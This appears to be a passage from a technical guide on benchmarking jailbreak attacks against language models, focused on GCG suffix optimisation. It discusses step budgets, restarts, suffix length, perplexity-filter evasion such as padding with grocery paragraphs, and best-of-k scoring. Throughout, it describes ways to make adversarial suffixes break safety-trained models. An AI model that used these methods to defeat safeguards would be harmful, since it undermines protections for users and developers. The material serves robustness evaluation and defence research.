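Sometimes the two measures disagree outright. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) describes an attack on LLaDA, a language model that fills in a whole response gradually instead of writing it from left to right. In one set of candidate prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. When the optimised text came before the request, the share of attacks that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one. GCG was designed for models that write from left to right, so the gap may be smaller on those, but a benchmark that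 tests only the final prompt can miss successes on any model.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness tests, judges the current prompt at every step by default. A single run therefore gives a full curve of attack success rate (ASR) against steps. But the attack also gets hundreds of chances to succeed on each request, so the resulting ASR isn't comparable with one based on final suffixes.

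The combination of the two curves suggests what to do next:

| Loss | ASR | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | Keep doubling the steps |
| Flat | Rising | Keep going, and judge more often |
| Falling | Flat | Check the implementation, the target and the judge |
| Flat | Flat | Try restarts before settling on this count |

### When a fault matters more than the step count

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended Jia and colleagues' I-GCG attack to remove mismatches between the system the attack optimises against and the system that finally answers. They tested the new attack, I²-GCG, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, using 50 AdvBench requests and three random seeds, and then changed one part at a time.

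| Version of the attack | Steps | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | up to 500 | 99.3% |
| Full attack, shorter run | 100 | 88.0% |
| Gradients used to choose candidates | 100 | 42.7% |
| Same starting suffix for every request | 100 | 36.0% |
| No check that tokens match at inference | 100 | 9.3% |
| Filter left out of the optimisation | 100 | 8.0% |

Five times as many steps added 11.3 points. Leaving out the token check cost 78.7 points, about seven times as much.

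The attack needs the token check because it searches over tokens, while a real attacker sends text. Suppose the search settles on the two tokens "sun" and "flower". As text, they form "sunflower", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. If it does, the model receives an input that the attack never tested. Chen and colleagues didn't run the faulty version for 500 steps, but there is little reason to think more steps would help, because the attack would still be optimising an input that the model never receives.

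Many tools check only that the suffix, taken alone, keeps the same tokens when it is decoded and re-tokenised. *AdversariaLLM* points out that tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the request or the chat template, so it re-tokenises the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing checks did. These were a small share of candidates, but 94% of runs had at least one. Together with other tokenisation fixes, it raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and algorithm.

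A builder can check for faults like these before starting longer runs. One check is to convert each candidate to text, tokenise the full prompt again and discard the candidate if the tokens differ. Another is to run the attack on an undefended model with a harmless target. If it fails there, its failure against a defence isn't evidence that the defence works. The way the software generates responses can also affect the results. With Llama 3.1 8B, *AdversariaLLM* found that standard batched generation matched one-at-a-time generation only 19% of the time over 256 tokens, compared with 71% for its own method. A suffix can therefore succeed during the search and fail in the final scoring even though the model hasn't changed.

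Restoring the gradients gave 42%, 82% and 4% on the three seeds, so their mean is a poor estimate of the size of the effect. The full attack also reuses earlier suffixes, as I-GCG does, so the 100-step count leaves out some of the search. The 500-step version could stop early, while the 100-step version always ran to the end, so some of the 11.3-point difference may come from stopping at a success instead of searching past it. Chen and colleagues judge success by checking for refusal phrases, which probably makes all the rates too high but is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points between two versions of the same attack.

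With the full attack, most of the fixed defences that Chen and colleagues tested fell to nearly 0% robustness, meaning that almost no responses were refusals. Defences that randomly alter the prompt kept 62% to 88% robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness disrupts the search and hides suffixes that would work, so they don't take these higher scores as proof of strength.

### Longer runs that never succeed: the TrapSuffix study

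In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a suffix search against their defence for far more than 500 steps without a single success. They choose 100 strings that are rare in ordinary text, called traps, and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing them attract the search but seldom lead to a harmful response. If such a suffix works anyway, the defender can recognise it by the trap.

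They then ran GCG against a defended Qwen-2.5-7B, with an attacker who knew all the traps.

| Steps | Mean loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The defence may be sound, in which case no amount of searching would find a working suffix for most of these requests. Or the attack may be optimising the wrong objective. It keeps making the target opening more likely, but on this model that opening no longer leads to a harmful answer, although another route might.

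These results are inconclusive. The loss fell by about 0.12 with each doubling of the step count and showed no sign of levelling off, so by the usual test the attack hadn't converged. The search was also smaller than the step count suggests. Du and colleagues list 64 candidates per step for GCG, compared with the usual 512. If the long runs kept that setting, their 4,000 steps tested 256,000 candidates, the same number as 500 steps at 512.

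How the loss was calculated also matters. The formula sums the loss over all the target's tokens, and on that scale 0.952 corresponds to a 39% chance of producing the whole target. The attack would then have come close to its goal with no benefit, which suggests that the objective was wrong. If 0.952 is instead an average per token, the chance of producing a 15-token target would be less than one in a million, and the attack would have been far from its goal.

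To separate the two readings, an evaluator can change only the objective, keeping the same steps, candidates, permitted tokens and starting points. The new objective would reward harmful responses as a whole, as REINFORCE-GCG does, instead of one fixed opening. If the ASR rises, the first attack was stuck. If it stays at zero, the case for a sound defence is stronger, provided that the same attack does well on the undefended model at the same length. Du and colleagues don't report that control for the long runs. With shorter runs, GCG succeeded on only 28 of 100 requests against the undefended Qwen model, so the attack was weak even without a defence.

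The evaluator can first check the objective with less compute by writing the target opening into the response and letting the model continue. If the continuation is harmless, even an attack that reached zero loss would not have succeeded.

The paper already contains some of the evidence, but its definition of ASR obscures it. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response is harmful and the suffix contains no trap, so a harmful response that the defender could trace counts as a failure. The next table adds up the results for three models with 100 requests each.

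| Attack | Harmful responses, no defence | Harmful responses, TrapSuffix | Counted as successes, TrapSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| JSAA (random search) | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Transfer | 208 | 91 | 0 |

The drop for JSAA supports the first reading, because JSAA doesn't use gradients and a defence that only misled gradients shouldn't have stopped it. The Transfer attack supports the second. It drops some of the constraints that GCG places on the response, and it obtained 91 harmful responses out of 300 (30% by the usual definition). These results show that a suffix can still elicit the harmful behaviour and that GCG's failure is a poor guide to how many requests are breakable, but they don't show that an attacker who avoids the traps could succeed, because all 91 suffixes contained traps.

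The abstract's average ASR of below 0.01% is also wrong, because the entries in the results table are proportions and their average of 0.01 is about 1%. Counting every harmful response, the rate over all five attacks was 124 in 1,500, or 8.3%.

### How success grew with compute in earlier experiments

An ASR near zero can also rise slowly if the attack continues. The most systematic evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked models from two older families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used classifiers, such as spam detectors, because a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker. They ran GCG with ten adversarial tokens for up to 128 steps.

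Attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack, both for undefended models and for adversarially trained ones, though training changed how much compute a given success rate required. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against undefended Pythia models and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of adversarial training.

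Howe and colleagues describe the rise with a straight line between the logarithm of the compute κ and the logarithm of the odds of success. This is the same as

ASR / (1 − ASR) = c · κᵃ

where c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. Take a = 1 and an ASR of 2% as an invented example. One doubling raises the ASR to 3.9%. On 200 requests, that is four more successes, and an evaluator could easily take the curve for flat. Ten doublings raise it to about 95%.

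The doubling test is therefore least reliable when the ASR is very low, as it is for strong defences. It helps to look at several doublings together and to watch the loss on the requests where the attack hasn't yet succeeded.

If a is positive, the formula always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't describe a defence under which some requests have no working suffix. It fits the range of compute that Howe and colleagues tested, but that doesn't justify using it to predict the result of a run a thousand times longer. Their results are also mainly for classifiers. The one generative test, on Qwen2.5 chat models, gave similar results but covered far fewer models. The TrapSuffix runs, which came later and were over 30 times as long in steps, stayed at zero throughout.

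### One long run or several short ones

A gradient attack can get stuck at a suffix that no single step improves much. More steps from there achieve little, but a new run may find a better suffix. In research on image classifiers, restarting sometimes helped much more than adding steps.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a classifier to resist small changes to its input images. It still labelled 57.4% of images correctly under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack, so by the doubling test the attack had converged. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 random restarts per image, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because he used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Still, the restarts probably exposed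 several points' worth of failures that the extra steps had missed.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already used restarts to tell a false defence from a real one. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits with PGD, the image attack that the text attack is named after. One defence they tested was Clean Logit Pairing, a training method that takes little compute and was supposed to make a classifier robust.

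| Attack | Accuracy, Clean Logit Pairing | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 small steps, one run | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 larger steps, one run | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 larger steps, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 88.0% |

The restarts eliminated the first defence's remaining robustness and reduced the second's by less than five points. To find out why, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a successful attack. The defence had made the loss surface so uneven that most runs got stuck, but successful attacks still existed. TrapSuffix is also designed to make the loss surface uneven, so restarts would be a natural test for it.

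Running 10,000 restarts of GCG is impractical. At the 20 minutes per request that Mazeika and colleagues measured, they would take 139 days for one request. In language model benchmarks, restarts and steps have to share the same compute budget, so adding restarts makes each run shorter.

BOSS, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, splits 500 GCG steps, the same number as one ordinary run, into two stages. It first does ten runs of 30 steps each, all from the same initial suffix but with different random draws. It then picks four of the ten results and continues each for 50 steps. It chooses one of the 14 suffixes from the two stages before any final testing, so the improvement doesn't come from counting the attack as successful if any of the 14 works.

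Xiao and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They optimised it on 20 HarmBench behaviours, using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model for the search, and tested it on 200. BOSS raised GCG's attack success rate on that model from 43.7% to 78.7%.

Much of this gain came from the rule for choosing suffixes. GCG chooses the suffix with the lowest average loss. BOSS first excludes suffixes that leave too many requests above a loss threshold, then ranks the rest by a mix of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1 on four requests and 4.0 on a fifth, and another has 1.0 on all five. GCG would choose the first because its average is lower, 0.88 against 1.0. With a threshold of 1.5, BOSS may prefer the second because it keeps all five requests below the threshold, while the first keeps only four.

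| Where the new rule applied | ASR on the source model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG, one run | 43.7% |
| Only to choose which runs to continue | 55.0% |
| Only to choose the final suffix | 65.2% |
| Both | 78.7% |

The second and fourth rows use the same search and differ only in how they choose the final suffix. That choice accounts for 23.7 of the 35 points gained, or about two thirds. The comparison has no version that uses several short runs with the plain average loss for both choices, so it doesn't show how much the short runs achieve on their own. In another test, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial runs while holding the total at 500 steps. On average, using several runs gave better transfer to other models than using one. Success often peaked at around ten runs and could fall with more. But extra runs also give the selection rule more suffixes to choose from, so this test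 doesn't isolate the effect of restarts either.

The gain varies widely with the attack and the model. With Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the source, BOSS raised GCG from 70.5% to 81.0%, I-GCG from 23.5% to 78.5%, and the GJO attack only from 71.5% to 72.5%. The standard deviations in the results table are placeholders, according to its caption, so we can't tell whether the smallest gain is more than noise.

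Xiao and colleagues also report that BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195. The same number of steps with the same number of candidates should need about the same computation, so the staged search alone doesn't explain the saving. Running the short searches in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the FLOPs.

BOSS's rule can't be applied to most benchmarks, because they attack each request separately and so produce only one loss per suffix. The builder can still use the pilot set to decide how to divide the budget. For a total of 2,000 steps per request, the builder might compare one run of 2,000 steps with four of 500 and ten of 200, and judge the final suffix of every run. The final losses help explain the result. If they vary widely between seeds, the outcome depends heavily on luck, and more restarts are likely to help. If they are all about the same and the loss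 is still falling, the runs are too short.

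## Choosing how many tokens the attacker controls

Most GCG evaluations give the attacker a 20-token suffix, another default from 2023. A longer suffix gives the attacker more ways to succeed, but it spreads the search over more positions and makes each step use more compute, which leaves less for additional steps and restarts. With a fixed compute budget, raising the adversarial token budget can therefore lower the measured attack success rate (ASR).

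### What a longer suffix allows and what the search finds

With Llama-2's vocabulary, each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by 32,000. If the rules allow suffixes up to a given length, raising the limit keeps every shorter suffix available, so the share of breakable requests can't fall. The measured ASR may still drop, because it depends on which suffixes the optimiser finds.

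The next table shows how much less thoroughly GCG searches as the suffix gets longer. It assumes that the request and target take up 80 tokens, that GCG uses its usual 256 shortlisted tokens per position and 512 candidates per step, and that every run gets as much compute as 500 steps with a 20-token suffix.

| Suffix length | Steps for the same compute | Share of the shortlist tested per step | Average swaps per position |
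|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10% | 25 |
| 100 | 278 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 132 | 0.7% | 0.4 |

At 300 tokens, more than half of the suffix would still be the filler text it started with.

A long suffix may not need to be subtle. If the target is "pear, plum, fig", a suffix slightly longer than that can contain an instruction to repeat those words, which an undefended chat model will normally follow. A working suffix therefore almost certainly exists for a harmless target like this, so if an optimiser can't find one, the failure is due to the optimiser.

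Searches do miss such easy solutions. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked a 70-million-parameter model by trying every vocabulary token at each attack position in turn. This search needed 11.7 attack tokens to force one randomly chosen target token half the time, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. An attacker with 33 tokens could write out a four-token target eight times. The model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a plain request might not have worked, but the figures still show how many tokens one greedy search needed, not the length of the shortest possible attack.

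When Fort changed the model's input vectors directly, controlling a single position was enough to force about 24 target tokens. By that measure, one free vector gave as much control as roughly 200 text tokens, so a budget of 20 positions gives the attacker far more control in an embedding-space attack than in a text attack.

### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided the difficulty of judging harm by banning one harmless word. A response counts as unsafe only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word and kept 285 for the final test. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models never to output the word: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and Llama-IT, an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama.

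Kim and colleagues' main defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to prefer the one without the banned word. The three models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions before training and on 100% afterwards. Kim and colleagues then used GCG to find suffixes that worked on many questions. With these suffixes attached, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

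Next the researchers trained the models further on questions with GCG suffixes attached. The models then avoided the word on 99% to 100% of plain questions and on 100% of questions with new suffixes that GCG had found against the earlier version. But when the researchers ran GCG against the newly trained models, using much larger attacks than they had used on the original models, the rate fell to 8.7% for Llama-IT, 0% for Vicuna and 7.7% for Llama-2-chat.

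| Model | No defence | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, no chat template |

The last entry needs a qualification, because GCG succeeded only after Kim and colleagues removed the chat template, which a user of a hosted model can't do. The defence held under the stricter rules, with the normal template in place. A 200-token suffix and 3,000 steps got Llama-2-chat to produce only odd capitalisations such as "PUrPLe", which the definition counts as safe. Kim and colleagues had also asked it by hand to join up pieces of the word, with the same result, so the shortcut of requesting the target doesn't always work on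 a model trained against it.

Each suffix took an average of 12 hours on one A100 processor, 36 times as long as the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues measured for an ordinary GCG run. But the same suffix was used for the whole test set, so the time per test question was only about two and a half minutes.

An evaluator who stopped at the usual 20 tokens might well have reported these defences as strong. But the study doesn't show how much of the attack's success came from length, because Kim and colleagues listed settings that worked easily and usually raised length and steps together. They note that shorter searches could also have succeeded, but with lower odds. Attacks on models trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, needed only 50 tokens and 200 steps.

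### Length in training and length at test

Developers who use adversarial training also have to choose a suffix length, and longer suffixes make training slower. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that resisting suffixes of length M requires training on suffixes whose length grows only as √M. By their analysis, if attackers quadruple the length of their suffixes, the defender only needs to double the training length.

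They proved this for a much simpler system. The prompt is a list of N solved linear-regression examples, and the model predicts the answer to one more. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift the inputs of each by a limited distance. For a model trained against M_train shifted examples and tested against M_test, the expected squared error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

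where d is the number of dimensions in each example. The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same as long as that ratio does.

The proof assumes a one-layer transformer with linear attention, trained indefinitely from a particular starting point. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is easier to analyse than the loss itself. Neither suffix may be much longer than the original prompt, and the distance the attacker may shift each example must grow as √d. The result is only an upper bound with unknown constants, so a developer can't conclude from it that training against 11-token suffixes is enough to resist 120-token ones.

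Fu and colleagues trained five chat models against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train), then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test). For GCG, the ASR rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20 tokens cut the ASR by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. On Vicuna, that training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

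These correlations support the general pattern more than the square root specifically, since any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with the ASR too. The pattern was also less consistent for attacks the models hadn't trained against. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix one token at a time, and zero for GCQ, another search over tokens. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, longer training suffixes didn't consistently help. PAIR's ASR on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token training, but only to 55% with 50-token training.

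A benchmark should test defences on suffixes longer than those used in training. If a defence is trained and tested on 20-token suffixes, the ratio is 0.22. Testing it on 120-token suffixes raises the ratio to 0.55, the same as for a model trained on 10 tokens and attacked with 30.

Some developers instead train in embedding space, where the limit is how far each input vector may move. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to this case and gives an error bound that falls as the distance permitted in training grows. Because this training limits distance rather than token count, evaluators have no training length to exceed and should test several attack lengths.

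### Attacker tokens against reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the amount of reasoning can change how many tokens an attack needs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning and the number of attack tokens on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In the main tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked span of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a specific answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one.

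In the many-shot attack, the attacker fills the span with examples of the wrong behaviour. More attack tokens raised the success rate, but for any fixed number of tokens, the rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little extra reasoning first helped the attack, probably because the model needed some reasoning to work out the pattern.

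Unlike extra tokens in GCG, each new many-shot example adds evidence for the pattern and needs no search, so the attack avoids the optimisation problems of a long suffix. A chart of attack strength therefore shouldn't plot thousands of many-shot tokens on the same axis as 20 optimised ones.

Zaremba and colleagues also optimised input vectors directly. With no limit on the vectors' size, adding more of them quickly pushed the attack success rate close to 100%. When the researchers limited the vectors to the average size of a normal embedding, more reasoning helped the defence, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well at every level of reasoning tested.

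The results were less clear for harmful requests, which are what most jailbreak benchmarks contain. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original wording and up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, where more reasoning didn't clearly help. More reasoning also didn't help much against a language model that kept rephrasing the requests. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity about which answers break the rules, since a rephrased request may have a legitimate answer that the judge still marks as harmful. That is plausible, but it means the clearer arithmetic results don't carry over directly to a jailbreak benchmark. Human testers did find the model harder to break when it reasoned more, needing 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest.

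Later work supports the main finding but limits its scope. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but the effect reversed when the attacker could access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust.

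An evaluator should therefore fix the reasoning setting when comparing suffix lengths and record how much reasoning the model actually does. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made it easier to attack. Recording only the requested setting would not reveal this drop in reasoning.

### When extra tokens add little

Some tokens in a finished suffix have no effect. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave each suffix position an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and let the optimiser lower the weights of unhelpful positions. They removed tokens whose weights became small, and restored any whose removal raised the loss. They tested this on 50 AdvBench requests and three models, with 250 steps per run.

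| Average over three models | 20 tokens | 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens removed | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| ASR, ordinary GCG | 77% | 81% |
| ASR with removal | 77% | 78% |
| Time saved | 16.5% | 17.0% |

In the most extreme example, removing unneeded tokens cut a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. On average, though, it removed less than one token from a 20-token suffix and about two from a 30-token one, so most of the tokens contributed to the attack. Most of the time saved came from one model, Llama-2-7B. A token that is useless in the final suffix may still have helped earlier in the search.

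In the same table, ordinary GCG gained four points of ASR with ten more tokens but took 20% longer. With 50 requests per model, four points is only two requests, and Mu and colleagues judged success by keywords, so the gain could easily be noise.

With more tokens, other attacks stop improving or get worse. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark study in which ASR rose with suffix length and then levelled off. For the template-and-search attack that reached 90% on Llama-2, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that 25 tokens worked best on Gemma-7B in runs of 1,000 iterations. Longer suffixes were harder to optimise, and very long ones often led the model to answer an unrelated request. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest ASR, even though their loss wasn't the worst. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They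 Reach Users* (2025) reports that a 30-token suffix did worse on new prompts than a 20-token one, and suggests that suffixes meant to work on many prompts may also overfit.

By contrast, ASR kept rising with suffix length for *LARGO* (2025), an attack that optimises vectors inside the model and turns them into readable text. On Llama-2-7B, its ASR was 13.0% with 50 tokens, 19.5% with 100, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300. LARGO doesn't swap tokens one at a time, which may be why extra length hinders it less. A plateau therefore depends on the attack and its compute budget, and it doesn't rule out longer suffixes being more dangerous.

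### Limiting improbability instead of length

Token count may be the wrong thing to limit, because a short suffix isn't necessarily a more realistic attack. Twenty tokens of gibberish are easier to filter out than 200 tokens of ordinary prose.

An alternative is to limit perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, but attackers can easily manipulate an average over the whole prompt. Kim and colleagues added a perplexity filter to their DPO-trained models, and it stopped every GCG suffix. But when they put five copies of a paragraph about grocery shopping before the prompt, the average perplexity fell below that of normal questions, and the share of responses without "purple" dropped from 100% to between 0% and 24.2%.

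Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, check every window of eight tokens instead, so padding elsewhere doesn't help. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to estimate P(b | a), the probability that token b follows token a. A window of eight tokens has seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

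PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

The prompt passes only if every window scores below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. This allows some strange text but not a long run of it. For example, if a normal pair has a probability of one in a hundred and a bizarre pair one in a billion, a window with two bizarre pairs scores 10,000 and passes, while one with three scores 100,000 and fails.

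The filter stopped nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes, which is consistent with the objection. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to search only text that would pass the filter, and tested them on ten models with 300 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Mean ASR, no filter | Mean ASR, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (template and random search) | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
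| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG still beat PAIR and BEAST, which produce fairly natural text by design. It therefore makes little sense to leave GCG out of a benchmark just because its ordinary output is easy to filter. However, the filter lowered PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 82% to 63%, and a stricter threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary text cut it to about 25%.

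In a smaller test, PRS reached the same 62% ASR against a filter based on a language model's perplexity, but it took about 4.5 times as much compute. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that such filters can look strong only because testing them takes so much compute.

Their limit is less reliable in other languages because its counts come from a mainly English collection. It rejected one of 300 HarmBench requests in English, but 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish. A benchmark in those languages would need new counts. The limit also doesn't restrict length, so it works best alongside a token budget.

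### A rule for choosing and reporting length

A benchmark that compares attacks should hold suffix length and compute fixed, as *Claudini* does. A benchmark that compares defences should set a common upper limit on suffix length and let the attack use whichever length works best against each defence, because a fixed short length may match one defence's training better than another's.

Here is an invented pilot on one defence, with 50 requests and the same compute at every length.

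| Suffix length | Requests broken, normal compute | Requests broken, four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 16 |
| 40 | 17 | 24 |
| 80 | 11 | 29 |
| 160 | 6 | 21 |

The best length is 40 tokens at the normal budget and 80 at the larger one. A builder who tested only the normal budget would have concluded that 80 tokens were too many. The procedure that follows from this is short:

1. Start at 20 tokens and keep doubling, with the same compute at each length, until the ASR clearly falls.
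2. Repeat the best length and the next longer one with several times the compute. If the longer one now wins, keep going.
3. If the defence used adversarial training, include at least one length well above its training length.
4. Fix the length for each defence before the final test.

To save compute, the attack can start short and lengthen the suffix only for requests that resist, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* does.

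The report should give the ASR at every length in the pilot, along with the compute used. It should state the number of tokens the attack optimised and the amount of fixed text the attacker added separately, because a count of suffix tokens alone would leave out Kim and colleagues' grocery paragraph. It should also say whether the attacker could alter the chat template, what filter the text had to pass and, for a reasoning model, how much reasoning the model did.

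## Scoring by the best of k attempts

More steps and a better-chosen length improve the suffix, but the usual protocol tests it with a single greedy response, while a real attacker can query the model again. Best-of-k scoring therefore counts a request as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The score rises with k even when the attack and the model stay the same, so an evaluator who reports it must also report k and what counted as an attempt.

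### What k can count

| One attempt is | Attacker it represents | Extra compute per attempt, with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| a new response to the same suffix | a user who regenerates the answer, or many users who share one prompt | about a ninetieth of a step |
| the final suffix of a new restart | someone with the weights who repeats the whole search | a full run |
| an intermediate suffix of the same run | someone who tests suffixes during the search | one response, because the suffix already exists |
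| a prompt from a different attack method | someone who tries every published attack | a full run of the other attack |

BOSS's restarts count as one attempt in total, because it tests only the suffix it selects.

Published success rates use very different values of k. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists how many responses each attack submits for scoring. GCG submits one, after 500 steps. PAIR submits up to 90, and the template-and-search attack that reached 90% on Llama-2 submits up to 10,000. Differences between these attacks' published success rates therefore reflect the number of responses scored as much as the attack methods.

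Changing how many responses each attack may generate can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. Rewriting scored 64% and the fictional scenario 32% when rewriting could generate up to 25 responses and the scenario attack only one. When each could generate at most five, rewriting scored 16% and the fictional scenario 66%. The second test also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole change.

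Attempts that share a suffix also share its quality. Suppose one suffix in ten draws a harmful response half the time and the other nine never do. Ten random suffixes with one response each will break the request 40% of the time, while ten responses to one random suffix will break it only 10% of the time. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives the general formula for N variants of a prompt with M responses to each:

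ASR(N, M) = mean over requests of 1 − [mean over variants of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ

Here p is the chance that one response to a particular variant is harmful. For a fixed number of responses, spreading them over more variants never lowers the average success rate. But more variants take more compute with GCG, which has to run a new search for each independent suffix.

The attempts also have to differ. Under greedy decoding, fifty attempts with the same suffix produce identical responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median and dividing it by the number of attempts. Its main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value shows that there were effectively fewer than k attempts. A high value is weaker evidence that the attempts differed in substance, because fifty differently worded refusals would also score high.

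### Estimating a best-of-k score

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02, this is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty.

An evaluator doesn't know p, but can draw n responses to a request and count the c harmful ones. Putting c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula's curve flattens as p rises, so overestimates of p add less than underestimates take away. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an unbiased alternative from research on code generation. It calculates the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain at least one success:

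best-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 100 responses are harmful and k is 50. The share of groups of 50 that contain neither harmful response is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or 24.7%, so the estimate is 75.3%. The first formula gives 64%.

The estimator needs at least k responses. If n equals k, it can only return 0 or 1 for each request, so a larger n gives a steadier result. A single set of 100 responses provides the score for every k from 1 to 100, so the evaluator can plot the whole curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses the same counts to calculate the expected number of attempts up to the first success, (n + 1)/(c + 1), which is about 34 here.

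These calculations treat the attempts as interchangeable, which is reasonable for responses to one suffix or for restarts with random seeds. Intermediate suffixes come in a fixed order and may improve along the way, so the evaluator should report the observed result at each step instead.

### Why the average success probability misleads

Another error is to average p over all requests and put the average into the formula, because models with the same average can score differently over several attempts. Suppose two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 requests. On the first, every request has p = 0.02. On the second, two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do. Both models score 2% with one attempt, but with fifty attempts the first scores 64% and the second still scores 2%.

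The best-of-k score rises more slowly as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, increases. When p varies between requests, the true score is therefore lower than the one calculated from the average p, so the evaluator has to estimate the score for each request and then average the results.

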